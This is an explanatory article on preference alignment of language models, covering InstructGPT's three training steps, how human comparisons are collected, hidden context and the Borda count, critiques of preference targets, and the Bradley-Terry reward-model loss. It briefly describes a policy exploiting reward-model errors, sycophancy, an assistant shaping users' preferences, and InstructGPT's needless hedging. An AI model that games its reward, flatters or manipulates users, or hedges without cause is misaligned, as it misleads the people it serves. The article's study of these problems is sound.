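# Preference alignment of language models: how a reward model scores responses, and how this differs from instruction fine-tuning

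## From predicting text to preference alignment

Preference alignment trains a language model on judgements about which of two responses to the same request is better. It comes late in a chatbot's development, after the model has trained on a huge quantity of text and can continue almost any passage fluently. In the classic form, people make the judgements, a second model learns from them to score responses, and the language model is then trained to produce responses that score higher. Instruction fine-tuning is a simpler method that trains the model to imitate good responses. Since chatbots became popular, people have disagreed about how much preference alignment adds to instruction fine-tuning.

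### What a base model does

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given some text, a model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. To generate text, a program picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it and runs the model again. A base model is a language model trained only to predict the next token in existing text, mostly from the web. Training adjusts its parameters to give the token that actually came next a higher probability. The text a user supplies is the prompt, and all the text the model generates after it is the response.

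That objective does not take a user into account. Nathan Lambert's RLHF Book (2026) gives an example. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large base model from Meta, correctly continues with George W. Bush. It then adds the governor of Florida, a senator from Arizona, some dated news items, a line that looks like a search query and the weekday on which 2009 began. All of this is plausible as web text. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, responds to the same prompt with two sentences about Bush and his terms of office, then stops.

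A model trained only to predict text may respond to an instruction by writing more instructions. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, a paper from OpenAI, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) asked GPT-3, the company's base model of 175 billion parameters, in French for a short story about a frog that travels in time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 produced three more writing assignments in French, none of which included a frog. This is a sensible prediction, since a web page with one writing exercise probably has others. The researchers chose the prompt to illustrate the problem, but they did not hand-pick the output. They call the objective of predicting the next token on a web page "misaligned" because it differs from the objective of following a user's instructions helpfully and safely.

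The pretrained model often already has the ability to do the task. GPT-3 did better when the prompt opened with a few worked examples, which make a proper response the most likely continuation. But users should not have to write a request as if it were the start of a document. The usual remedy is fine-tuning, which trains the same parameters further on a smaller dataset chosen for the purpose.

One kind of fine-tuning uses terms from reinforcement learning, in which a system acts, receives a number called the reward, and changes so that the actions that received more reward become more likely. The RLHF Book gives the example of a thermostat that starts by switching the heater on and off at random, receives a point whenever the room is within two degrees of the target, and learns to heat the room when it is cold. The policy is the rule that assigns probabilities to actions in each situation.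 For a language model, the prompt is the situation and the response is the action, so the policy is the model itself, which assigns probabilities to possible responses to a prompt.

The thermostat's reward fits in a one-line formula, but nobody knows how to write a formula for how good a story about a frog is, so preference alignment uses human comparisons instead.

### One prompt through the three steps

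OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 into a set of models called InstructGPT, and the method it used became standard. Ouyang and colleagues give "Write a story about a wise frog" as an example instruction, and this one example is enough to show what each step does.

1. **Demonstrations.** A contractor writes a story about a wise frog. GPT-3 then trains on the story in the same way it trained on web pages, raising the probability of each of the contractor's tokens given the prompt and the tokens before it. This is instruction fine-tuning, also known as supervised fine-tuning or SFT. OpenAI had about 13,000 training prompts for it.

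2. **A reward model.** The fine-tuned model now produces between four and nine frog stories of its own, and a contractor ranks them. Perhaps one story forgets that the frog is wise and another rambles. The ranking yields a comparison for every pair of stories. A separate model, the reward model, takes in the prompt and one story and returns a single number. Its training pushes the number for the preferred story above the number for the other one. After 33,000 prompts' worth of rankings it can score stories that no contractor has read.

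3. **Optimisation.** The contractors now drop out. The policy, which starts as the fine-tuned model from the first step, gets the prompt and writes a new story. The reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the policy so that high-scoring responses become more probable. A penalty keeps the policy close to the model it started from, because the score is only a prediction of human judgement and a policy can learn to exploit its errors. OpenAI used 31,000 prompts here, without any human labels.

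In the project, each step had its own set of prompts, so a frog prompt may not have gone through all of them. The last two steps can also be repeated with new comparisons of the newest policy's responses, though most of OpenAI's comparisons used responses from models that had been through only the first step.

Much of the method's appeal is that a contractor who ranks stories only has to recognise a good one, whereas writing a demonstration requires her to produce one. The method also took little computing. Ouyang and colleagues report that, for the largest model, the first step took 4.9 petaflop/s-days and the reinforcement learning took 60, compared with 3,640 for GPT-3's original training. Given the French prompt, the finished model wrote about a lost and exhausted frog that jumps into a time machine.

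### Three meanings of one phrase

Writers use "preference alignment" to mean a goal, a family of methods or one particular method, and these don't always go together.

The goal is a model that behaves as people prefer. Many techniques serve this goal, and some don't involve comparing responses. Two examples are training on demonstrations and removing toxic documents from the training text.

The RLHF Book uses the term "preference fine-tuning" for every training step that changes a language model using comparisons between responses, or a score learned from such comparisons. This includes direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model on comparisons without a separate reward model.

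Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) refers specifically to the second and third steps above, which train a reward model on human comparisons and optimise a policy against it. In 2023 many people used "RLHF" for everything done to a model after base training, and some still do.

From here on, "preference alignment" and "preference training" both mean the whole family of methods, while "RLHF" means only the method with the separate reward model. Instruction fine-tuning is neither, even when it is meant to please users, because a demonstration doesn't show which responses are worse.

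Defining preference training by its use of comparisons excludes some similar methods. If a program checks whether the answer to a sum is correct and the model trains on the result, this is not preference training because no responses are compared, though people surely prefer correct answers. The definition also excludes using a second language model to score responses between 0 and 1, unless that model was trained on comparisons, even though it closely resembles a reward model.

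### Preferences, intentions, interests and values

Even if people supply every comparison, that does not settle what the policy ends up aligned to. Ouyang and colleagues aim to train models to act in accordance with the user's intention, which includes implicit intentions, such as wanting a truthful response, as well as the explicit instruction. The data they collected was narrower, recording which responses about 40 paid contractors ranked higher while following OpenAI's written guidance. They acknowledge that the procedure aligns GPT-3 to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labellers and researchers, and they claim no broader alignment to "human values".

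Intentions are the closest thing to stated preferences, but the two can still differ. The contractors did not write most of the prompts and could not see the setting they came from. One of the paper's sample prompts asks for five ideas for regaining enthusiasm for a career. It could come from someone about to resign or from a developer testing a careers app, and the better response might well be different for each. The contractor has to guess what the user intended, and the reward model is trained on preferences based on that guess.

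A person's interests are what is good for them, whether or not they ask for it. Ouyang and colleagues give the example of a business customer who wants a model that maximises the time people spend on its platform. A model could infer the customer's intention correctly and satisfy their preferences while making the platform's users worse off.

"Human values" is a larger claim still, since it covers people who never used the product and who disagree with each other. OpenAI's customers were drawn from a waiting list that began with its own employees. One group's rankings cannot settle a disagreement between groups, and Ouyang and colleagues think it impossible to train one system aligned to everyone's preferences. They suggest models that different groups could condition on their own preferences, which leaves open who gets a model and what happens to everyone else.

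The preferences labellers state also depend on their instructions. OpenAI told labellers to put helpfulness to the user first when it collected training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. For a harmful request, these two priorities can lead to opposite rankings. Instructions may also affect how much a model hedges. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT responded that there is no way to predict this accurately, and listed some factors. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that such hedging arose partly because they had told labellers to reward epistemic humility. If they are right, the reward model learned this preference from the rankings, and the policy learned it from the reward model and applied it to a question where hardly anyone would want a hedged answer.

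Stated preferences are still reasonable to train on. Developers can collect them in bulk, and for an ordinary request, the response a careful annotator ranks first is usually one the user would have liked. This is less often true when the annotator lacks context or cannot check the content.

### From paired comparisons to ChatGPT

In 1952 Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a method for turning paired comparisons into scores. It assumes that each item has a hidden strength, and that the chance of one item beating another depends on both their strengths. Reward models for language still rely on this assumption.

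Reinforcement learning from human judgement at first used direct scores. In TAMER, a 2008 system, people scored an agent's actions as it went along, and the agent learned from a model of those scores. In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues used comparisons instead. A person watched pairs of short clips from Atari games or simulated robots and picked the better clip in each pair. A reward predictor learned from these choices while the agent trained on the rewards it predicted. InstructGPT's last two steps have the same structure, with text responses in place of clips.

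Daniel Ziegler and colleagues brought the method to language models in 2019, for summarising text and for continuing it in a given style. The RLHF Book credits their paper with formalising much of the field's vocabulary, including the distance measure behind the penalty in step three. Nisan Stiennon and colleagues focused on summarisation in 2020, and InstructGPT follows their procedure closely. Earlier projects had trained models for one or two tasks, but in 2022 OpenAI trained InstructGPT on prompts its customers typed, which covered a much broader range. When the company announced ChatGPT later that year, it said it had used the same methods with slight differences in data collection.

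Some people soon doubted that preference training was necessary. Lambert recalls in the RLHF Book that "instruction tuning is enough for alignment" was a common phrase in 2023, especially among groups that could not spend $100,000 or more on human data. He thinks the evidence has since gone clearly against it, but he has built RLHF teams and tools since shortly after ChatGPT's release, so his view is worth checking against the experiments. DPO appeared in May 2023 and made preference training much cheaper to try, and Lambert says that by the end of that year serious open model releases were expected to include it.

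### Where preference training sits in a recent model

Developers now use "post-training" for everything that follows base training. The RLHF Book divides it into instruction fine-tuning, preference fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A verifiable reward is one that a program computes, for instance by running a test suite. Leading companies publish little about their recipes, but the Allen Institute for AI published a complete one in *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), which describes a family of models together with the data, code and intermediate checkpoints. Its stages match those in The RLHF Book, which is unsurprising because Lambert wrote the book and co-wrote the paper.

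The version for everyday chat, Olmo 3 Instruct, goes through the same broad sequence as InstructGPT, with nearly every ingredient changed.

| Stage | InstructGPT (2022) | Olmo 3 Instruct (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | About 13,000 prompts; contractors write demonstrations | About 2.15 million prompts; GPT-4.1 and other models write many of the responses |
| Comparisons | 33,000 prompts; contractors rank responses, and a reward model learns from the rankings | About 260,000 prompts; models supply the pairs, and DPO trains on them directly |
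| Reinforcement learning | 31,000 prompts; the reward model supplies the score | About 172,000 prompts; programs or a language model supply the score |

The middle row differs most from the classic picture. For many of the pairs, Ettinger and colleagues took responses from a large model, Qwen3 32B, and a much smaller one, Qwen3 0.6B, and labelled the large model's response as preferred. For others, a GPT model judged responses from a pool of models, and the worst became the rejected response. Neither procedure involves a person choosing between two responses. In the last stage, about 70% of the prompts concern mathematics, code or instructions that can be checked precisely, and a program computes the reward. The rest are general chat, and a language model scores each response between 0 and 1.

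By the definitions above, Olmo 3 Instruct has had preference training but not RLHF. Its sister model, Olmo 3 Think, writes out long reasoning before it answers. Ettinger and colleagues train it on comparisons mainly to improve capabilities such as mathematics and coding. They note that earlier work used this stage primarily to bring models closer to human values and preferences, the goal that gave preference alignment its name.

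Base training is also less separate from post-training than the textbook account suggests. A late phase of Olmo 3's base training included some instruction data and reasoning traces to prepare the model for post-training. Base training still took most of the time: about 47 of 56 days for the 32-billion-parameter Think model, with nine left for all of post-training.

Developers commonly follow this order of stages, but they don't have to. *WildTrace* (2026), a study of how to detect a model's training data, followed it when retraining the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, starting DPO from the instruction-tuned checkpoint and reinforcement learning from the DPO checkpoint. A variant called Olmo 3 RL-Zero applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model. Ettinger and colleagues tested what DPO contributes to the 7-billion-parameter Think model. Reinforcement learning directly after instruction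 fine-tuning raised the average over a set of benchmarks from 70.1 to 71.9, while including DPO between the two stages raised it to 74.1. Each figure comes from one evaluation run, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the size of the gap.

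## What a human comparison records

In the classic method, a reward model learns about quality only from people's preferences for one response over another. What it can learn therefore depends on who those people are and what they thought they were judging.

### How developers collect comparisons

OpenAI hired InstructGPT's contractors through Upwork, a freelancing company, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. In the screening test that Ouyang and colleagues describe, candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked responses, and the researchers checked the results against their own, with a soft cut-off of 75% agreement. OpenAI therefore picked its judges partly because they already agreed with its researchers. Candidates also wrote responses to delicate prompts and said which cultural groups they felt able to judge for. Of the 19 contractors who later filled in an anonymous survey, three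 quarters were under 35, and 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American.

For each prompt, a contractor saw between four and nine responses. She rated each one from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it gave harmful advice. She then ranked the responses, and OpenAI encouraged ties between those that seemed about equally good. Written guidelines explained what counted as helpful, truthful and harmless. Under the version for the final evaluations, contractors were to decide borderline cases by asking which response they would rather get from a customer assistant trying to help them with the task. The guidelines changed during the project, so labels from different months don't all follow the same rules.

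Ranking produces many comparisons quickly. An ordering of n responses contains n(n−1)/2 pairs, so four responses yield 6 pairs and nine yield 36. But those 36 pairs hold much less information than 36 separate judgements would. Nine responses can be ordered in 362,880 ways, whereas 36 independent either-or choices have about 69 billion possible outcomes. Nearly all of those outcomes contain a loop, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. A contractor who has to produce a ranking cannot record a loop, even if she would have produced one by judging each pair separately. Ouyang and colleagues also found that the pairs from one ranking were highly correlated. When they shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfit after a single pass, so they kept each prompt's pairs in one batch.

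Many developers show labellers just two responses. According to Lambert's chapter *Preference Data* in his RLHF Book, labellers usually rate the pair on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". A five-point scale allows a tie. In its early work, Anthropic used an eight-point scale, which has no midpoint and so forces a choice. It then reduced each rating to which response won before training the reward model. Some products also collect comparisons from users. ChatGPT, for example, has shown people two responses and asked which is better.

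Lambert describes a smaller contract for human preference data as costing about $500,000 and lasting six weeks, with weekly deliveries. Buyers can expect to discard more of the early batches, while they and the vendor are still working out what data is needed. Developers also prefer on-policy comparisons, in which the responses come from the model they are training or a close relative, so an old dataset becomes less useful as the model changes. Lambert says that, as of 2026, no open model comes with its full human preference data and the methods used to collect it.

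### Why ranking instead of marks

OpenAI collected both rankings of responses and marks out of seven, and trained the reward model on the rankings. Marks show whether the winner won narrowly, which a ranking doesn't, but people use scales differently. If a lenient judge gives one response 6 and a strict judge gives another 4, nobody can tell from the marks which response is better. When one judge compares both responses, her leniency applies to each, so it doesn't affect which one she ranks higher.

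There is a reasonable case for collecting ratings. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) asked people to rate responses on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the software stored as a number from 1 to 100. They wanted to capture how strongly people preferred one response to another, and they note that ratings can be turned into rankings but not the other way round. They also acknowledge that rating is harder, which makes one person's ratings noisier, and that ratings are less comparable between people than rankings are.

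A comparison also records only relative quality. The winning response is better than the alternatives shown but may still be bad. Lambert notes that a comparison can be useful for training even when every response to the prompt is wrong.

### What 73% agreement implies

InstructGPT's training labellers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, and a second group, who produced no training data, agreed 77.3% of the time. Random choices between two responses would match half the time, so the labellers' judgments had some shared basis. The second group had not taken the screening test, which suggests that the agreement didn't come merely from hiring like-minded people.

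These agreement rates limit how well any model can predict the labels. Suppose a fraction p of judges would prefer response A to response B. Ignoring ties, two judges picked at random then agree with probability p² + (1−p)². The best possible predictor always picks the more popular response, and it matches a random judge's label with probability p or 1−p, whichever is larger. If every pair divided the judges in the same proportion, 72.6% agreement would mean a split of about 84 to 16, and the best predictor would be right 84% of the time. If the judges were unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, the best predictor would be right only 72.6% of the time. The actual limit is presumably somewhere between these two figures. A reward model that matched 95% of its training labels would therefore have memorised some individual judges' choices. The 72.4% accuracy that OpenAI's reward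 models achieved in predicting their training labellers' choices is better than it looks, because even the best predictor would fall well short of 100%.

The agreement rate doesn't show whether judges disagreed because their tastes differ or because one of them made a mistake. To save money, most training pairs were judged by only one contractor each, so the labels don't show which pairs other judges would have disagreed on.

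### Four reasons for the same choice

To show a weakness in InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues asked it why it is important to eat socks after meditating. Its response included a claim that some experts believe eating a sock helps the brain come out of its altered state, a few more theories, and a statement that no hard scientific evidence supports them. Suppose a contractor compares this with a one-line response saying that there is no reason to eat socks, and prefers the long one. She might prefer it for at least four reasons.

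The annotator might enjoy the longer response more, which is a matter of taste. She might think that the user was joking and wanted someone to play along, which is a guess at the user's intention. She might believe that the experts exist, which is a mistaken judgement of fact. Or she might think both responses are silly but obey guidelines that put helpfulness first, and judge the longer one more helpful.

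The annotator's four possible reasons for her choice differ in what would change her mind. If she believed the experts were real, learning that they are invented would reverse her choice. If she misjudged what the user wanted, hearing from the user would reverse it, and if she was following guidelines, new guidelines would. If she simply liked the response better, none of this need change her preference. But the reward model trains only on the prompt, the two responses and the winner, so in all four cases it learns to score a fluent account of invented experts above a correct sentence.

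A persuasive response with an error the judge can't see is more worrying than the socks example, which would fool few contractors. Ouyang and colleagues give an example close to this, in which InstructGPT explains what a list does in a piece of code. The explanation reads well, but they note that it isn't quite correct. OpenAI generally told contractors to skip tasks they lacked the expertise for, but this helps only if they realise they lack it. A contractor who doesn't may believe she is judging whether a response is correct when she is judging how confident it sounds.

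Asking more judges helps if their mistakes are independent, because the mistakes tend to cancel out. It doesn't help if they all make the same mistake, such as believing a confident but wrong paragraph. It also can't correct for differences in taste, because those aren't mistakes.

Developers could have the person who wrote the prompt judge the responses, so that no one has to guess what the writer intended. But people may favour responses that agree with them, and this can train a model into sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. Lambert reports this as an open question, inspired by John Schulman, one of InstructGPT's developers.

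### Two cases that one score cannot capture

Now suppose that every judge is careful and well informed, and that they just want different things. Three judges rank three responses:

- Judge 1: A, then B, then C
- Judge 2: B, then C, then A
- Judge 3: C, then A, then B

Three judges compare responses A, B and C in pairs. By two to one, they prefer A to B (judges 1 and 3), B to C (judges 1 and 2), and C to A (judges 2 and 3). A reward model gives each response a single number, so it can't match all three majorities, because A's number would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's. The usual training method gives all three the same score and so predicts an even split for each pair, when the real split is two to one. Scores that rank A above B above C match five of the nine individual choices, while siding with the majority on every pair would match six.

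Each judge's choices in this example are consistent, so a separate score for each judge would fit them perfectly. The loop appears only in the pooled choices. Pooled preferences can therefore lack a consistent order, but the example doesn't show how often this happens with real responses.

A majority can also be perfectly consistent and still seem to give the wrong answer. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, imagine a company that trains a college admissions chatbot on its customers' comparisons. Most of the customers are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. So the chatbot learns to mention the grant less, which saves most users a little reading but leaves poorer students without information they need to pay for college.

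Suppose 80% of users lose 1 point of benefit when the response mentions the grant, and the other 20%, the poorer students, gain 20 points. Mentioning it gives an average benefit of 3.2 points but loses 80% of the comparisons. If the poorer students gained only 2 points each, the average would be −0.4, and leaving the grant out would be right by that measure. The comparisons would be the same in both cases, so collecting more of them would not show whether the response should mention the grant.

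### Hidden context and the Borda count

Siththaranjan and colleagues would call a user's income in this example hidden context, which they define as anything that affects the judge's choice but that the reward model never receives as input. Their definition also covers differences in taste between judges, a judge's random mistakes, and which guidelines she was following, so nearly every preference dataset has hidden context.

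With unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward model that can give each response any score, standard training provably produces scores that rank responses by their Borda count, a quantity from a well-known voting rule. A response's Borda count is the average probability that a judge prefers it to another response from the pool.

This can contradict the majority even when there is no loop. Suppose three of five judges rank the responses A, B, C, and the other two rank them B, C, A.

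| Response | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

Suppose most judges prefer response A to response B, and most prefer A to response C. The reward model can still score B highest if B beats C every time. If the developer had left C out, A would have scored higher than B. The choice of which responses to compare can therefore change which one the language model learns to produce, even if the judges' preferences stay the same.

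The Borda count also gives judges a reason to lie. If the three who like A best claim to rank B last, B's average falls to 40%, C's rises to 50% and A wins. This seems unlikely with contractors, who have little stake in the outcome and don't know how the others will vote. The risk is higher for a product that learns from its users' clicks on political questions.

The Borda count often puts responses in the same order as their average benefit. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that it does so when hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every response. The order can differ when hidden context affects some responses much more than others, as income does with the grant. For each judge, the Borda count reflects only the share of the pool that a response beats, so an enormous benefit may count for little more than a moderate one. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no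 algorithm can always recover the order of average benefit from comparisons alone. This limit isn't entirely bad, since they warn that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous too.

They propose a reward model that outputs a range of possible scores for each response, with a wider range where judges seem to be choosing on different grounds. They tested it on a public Anthropic dataset in which some labellers had chosen the more helpful response and others the more harmless one. The model detected this conflict without being told which labels were which. One version attributed 11% of the variation in scores to hidden context when trained on the helpfulness labels alone, 23% when trained on the harmlessness labels alone, and 47% when trained on both.

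The researchers then tested the models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful response. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful response above the safe one for 25.1% of these prompts. The best of the new models did so for 13.4% when the researchers judged each response by the bottom of its score range. Its accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model. The improvement on jailbreaks depended on using the bottom of the range. When the researchers used the average instead, the same model scored the harmful response higher more often than the ordinary model did. They measured only how the models scored responses and did not train a chatbot on the scores.

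### The objection to preferences as a target

All of this concerns how to turn preferences into a score, but Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that preferences are the wrong target. Their argument covers much more than language models, but each of its main premises applies to preference training.

Reward learning treats a choice as a preference plus random noise, but human errors aren't random. People respond to how a question is framed, and they weigh losses more heavily than gains. A reward model can predict choices without a correct theory of how people make them, but these errors matter once a policy trains on its predictions. If judges are biased toward long responses, the policy learns to write long responses whether or not anyone benefits.

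The next premise is that some values can't be traded off on a single scale. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of choosing between a democratic country where you risk poverty and a secure one with no political freedom. You might be unable to rank these without thinking them equal. If they were equal, a slight improvement to either would make you prefer it, and it doesn't. A score can't represent this, because it must either put one option above the other or make them equal. But Zhi-Xuan and colleagues concede that for narrow tasks, such as planning a trip or doing maths homework, people can usually make the trade-offs, so a single score is reasonable. Most of InstructGPT's prompts are of this kind. Labellers marked about 1% of the reward model's training prompts as asking for a moral judgement and about 8% as asking for an opinion.

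Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that preferences derive from people's reasons, which a comparison leaves out. Two judges can choose the same response, one because it is kind and the other because it is accurate, and then disagree about the next pair. A model that learns the choices without the reasons may go wrong in new situations. One reply is that a reward model starts out as a language model, which already has some grasp of words like "kind" and "accurate", and that thousands of comparisons may be enough to show which quality matters. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that language models may approximate such concepts but doubt that the models can reason with them reliably, a question better settled by experiments than by argument.

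Their last premise is that a person's preference for something doesn't show that providing it is good, which would hold even if a reward model predicted everyone's preferences perfectly. People adapt their preferences to poverty and addiction, and an assistant rewarded for satisfying preferences has an incentive to make them easier to satisfy. The standard reply is to aim at what people would want if they were better informed. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think this works when preferences change through learning. It doesn't help when someone takes up a new way of life, because neither their earlier nor their later preferences are better informed.

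"Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment" concludes that an AI system should meet the standards appropriate to its role, such as that of a good assistant, and that the people it affects should negotiate those standards. On this view, preferences are evidence about the standards.

They say RLHF already does roughly this. InstructGPT's contractors used written criteria to judge how well a response followed an instruction, rather than reporting what they wanted from life. So for InstructGPT, the objection changes the description of the method more than the method itself. It applies more strongly to a company that trains on whichever response its users click, with no guidelines.

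The proposal has a problem too, since people may never agree on the standards. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that principles are easier to agree on than a ranking of every outcome, and that developers can use the standards people would agree to if they negotiated. But someone has to decide what people would agree to, and at present that is mostly the company that writes the guidelines.

### Whose preferences count

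Kirk and colleagues set out to measure how much the choice of judges matters. In late 2023 they recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries, including samples matched to the census in the UK and the US. Participants held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models, many about subjects on which they expected people to disagree. They rated the responses without guidelines on what makes a response good.

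The models' ranking depended on who was rating. Compared with the overall ranking, Google's PaLM 2 dropped four places among Americans, a small Llama model dropped seven in Asia, and a small Mistral model rose seven in Africa. The ranking also depended on the subject. Zephyr, another small open model, did well on controversial topics and poorly when people could ask about anything. Some of this variation is noise. Results from random groups of 100 people varied so much that the top ten models were nearly tied.

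They then tested how much it matters who chooses the model. They drew small groups from the American sample, let each group pick the model it rated highest on average, and measured how well that model suited everyone else. Groups of ten were more likely than groups of 100 to pick a model that people liked less. Groups made up only of men tended to pick models that suited everyone else less well. Compared with representative groups, groups of 100 white participants picked models that were slightly better for the population as a whole but worse for non-white participants, so an average can hide worse results for some people.

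No model suited most people. When American participants compared the most popular model with three others, they rated it highest 45% of the time, where chance would give 25%. All of the participants were English speakers working on a crowdsourcing site, and they were disproportionately white, Western and educated, so people in a more varied sample would probably disagree more.

A developer can keep a single score and change whose judgements go into it. Ouyang and colleagues, for example, suggest giving more weight to members of a minority group when the text affects that group. Alternatively, the developer can train a model to score each value separately, such as helpfulness or harmlessness, and combine the scores differently depending on the setting.

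The most ambitious option is to score responses separately for each person, which would remove the loop and keep any minority from being outvoted. But one person supplies little data. Participants in the PRISM study rated about 46 responses each, while each of OpenAI's contractors ranked responses to about 800 prompts. A personal reward model would therefore have to rely heavily on other people's judgements. Grouping people by demographics is a crude shortcut, because Kirk and colleagues found that people from different backgrounds often asked similar questions, and that individuals preferred different responses even to the same question.

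Personal scores also don't correct for preferences that are bad for the person who holds them or for others. For example, Kirk and colleagues mention participants who want models to seem human, despite evidence that this is harmful.

*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) argues that even methods designed for a plurality of values still treat preferences as uniform and unchanging. Developers also increasingly use language models to make the comparisons, as the Allen Institute did for Olmo 3. Those judgements reflect what the judging model learned in its own training. Lambert says that the balance of human and AI comparisons used to train the latest models is unknown, so outsiders can't tell whose preferences those models learned.

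## How a reward model learns to score a response

A reward model learns from thousands of comparisons, each showing which of two responses was preferred, to give a numerical score to a response that nobody has judged. Developers usually build it from a language model, because judging a response takes much of the same understanding of text as writing one.

### From a language model to a single number

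A language model represents each token of its input as a vector, which is a list of several thousand numbers. Each layer updates these vectors using information from earlier tokens. The output layer then converts the last token's vector into one number for every token in the vocabulary, and these numbers determine the probabilities for the next token.

To build InstructGPT's reward model, Ouyang and colleagues started from a model that they had already fine-tuned on demonstrations and removed this output layer. Its replacement, often called the reward head, returns a single number. Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Preference Representations*, write the usual calculation as follows:

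r(x, y) = h · w

Here x is the prompt, y is the response, r(x, y) is the score, h is the vector at the last token, and w is a list of weights as long as h. The head multiplies each number in h by its weight and adds up the results. In Llama 3 8B, a model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, h contains 4,096 numbers, so the head needs only 4,096 weights.

The program reads the score at the last token because each token's vector depends only on the text up to and including that token. Halfway through a story about a wise frog, the vector can't reflect an ending in which the frog does something stupid. Only the last vector can reflect the prompt and the whole response.

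The new head's weights typically start out random, so its first scores are meaningless. Training on comparisons then adjusts the head and, normally, the rest of the network.

### The Bradley-Terry formula and the loss

In the Bradley-Terry model, observed choices are noisy evidence of each item's hidden strength, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), an edition of Lambert's RLHF Book, explains. The chance that an item wins is its share of the two strengths, so an item of strength 3 beats an item of strength 1 three times in four. Strengths must be positive, but a network's output can be any number. Developers therefore take the strength to be e^r, where r is the score. A little algebra then gives the probability that a judge prefers response A to response B:

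P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The symbol σ stands for the logistic function, or sigmoid, which turns any number into a probability. If two responses have equal scores, the probability is 50%.

Training needs a measure of how badly the model predicted each choice, and this is the loss:

loss = −log σ(r_w − r_l)

r_w is the score of the winning response, r_l is the score of the losing response, and log is the natural logarithm. The expression inside the logarithm is the probability the model gave to the judge's actual choice. Training adjusts the network's parameters to reduce the average loss over all comparisons, which is the same as making the whole set of recorded choices as probable as possible. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes this as logistic regression on score differences. Logistic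 regression is a standard method for predicting which of two outcomes will occur.

Suppose the reward model scores one frog story 1.2 and another 0.2. The gap is 1, and σ(1) is 0.731, so the model predicts a 73.1% chance that a judge will prefer the first story. If she does, the loss is 0.313. If she prefers the second story, which the model gave a 26.9% chance, the loss is 1.313.

| First story's lead | Predicted preference for it | Loss if it wins | Loss if it loses |
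|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 0.313 | 1.313 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 0.127 | 2.127 |
| 3 | 95.3% | 0.049 | 3.049 |

A confident wrong prediction therefore costs far more than a confident right one saves.

The loss pushes the winner's score up and the loser's score down by equal amounts. The strength of the push is the probability the model gave to the outcome that didn't happen. If the first story wins, the push is 0.269, and a step one tenth of that size would move the scores to about 1.227 and 0.173. If the second story wins, the push is 0.731, and a step one tenth of that size would bring the scores closer, to about 1.127 and 0.273. A real training step changes parameters that affect the scores of all responses, so it can't move these two scores in isolation. For example, both scores may rise while the gap between them widens.

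If 100 judges compared these two stories and 73 chose the first, the training updates that widen the gap between their scores and those that narrow it would almost exactly cancel when the first story scored 1 point higher. But most pairs are judged only once. For these, a wider gap in the winner's favour always lowers the loss, so training never reaches a natural stopping point on that pair. Conflicting choices on similar pairs limit the gap, as does stopping training early. In *Lecture 2* of his course on RLHF, Lambert says that developers typically train reward models for a single pass through the data to avoid overfitting.

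### What a score means

Adding 5 to both stories' scores makes them 6.2 and 5.2. The gap is still 1, so the prediction is still 73.1% and the loss is still 0.313 or 1.313. Training therefore doesn't favour either set of scores over the other.

Judges normally compare responses to the same prompt, so a reward model's scores can shift by a different amount for each prompt without changing its loss. For example, the model could add 5 to the score of every response to the frog prompt and subtract 40 from the score of every response to a question about tax. *From Approximation to Emergence* includes a proof that any shift depending only on the prompt leaves all the predicted preferences unchanged. If a frog story scores 6.2 and a tax answer scores 1.1, the formula gives no reason to think the story is better.

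A score measures a response's quality only relative to other responses, because that is all the comparisons record. In a batch of bad stories, the least bad one still gets the highest score.

The gap between the scores of two responses to the same prompt is the natural logarithm of the odds that a judge prefers the higher-scoring one, so each extra point multiplies those odds by about 2.7. The gap measures how predictable the choice is, not how much better the response is. For example, if 99% of judges prefer a correct sum to one that is off by a penny, the gap should be 4.6. If 70% prefer a moving poem to a dull one, the gap should be only 0.85, even though the difference between the poems may matter much more to people than the penny does.

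OpenAI partly resolved the ambiguity by shifting all the scores by one constant, chosen so that the contractors' demonstrations had an average score of 0. If the demonstrations had averaged 3.4, for example, it would have subtracted 3.4 from every score. The reinforcement learning step uses the score itself, not just the difference between two scores, so the shift gives it a sensible starting level. The shift can't correct offsets that differ between prompts, because it changes the scores of the frog stories and the tax answers by the same amount.

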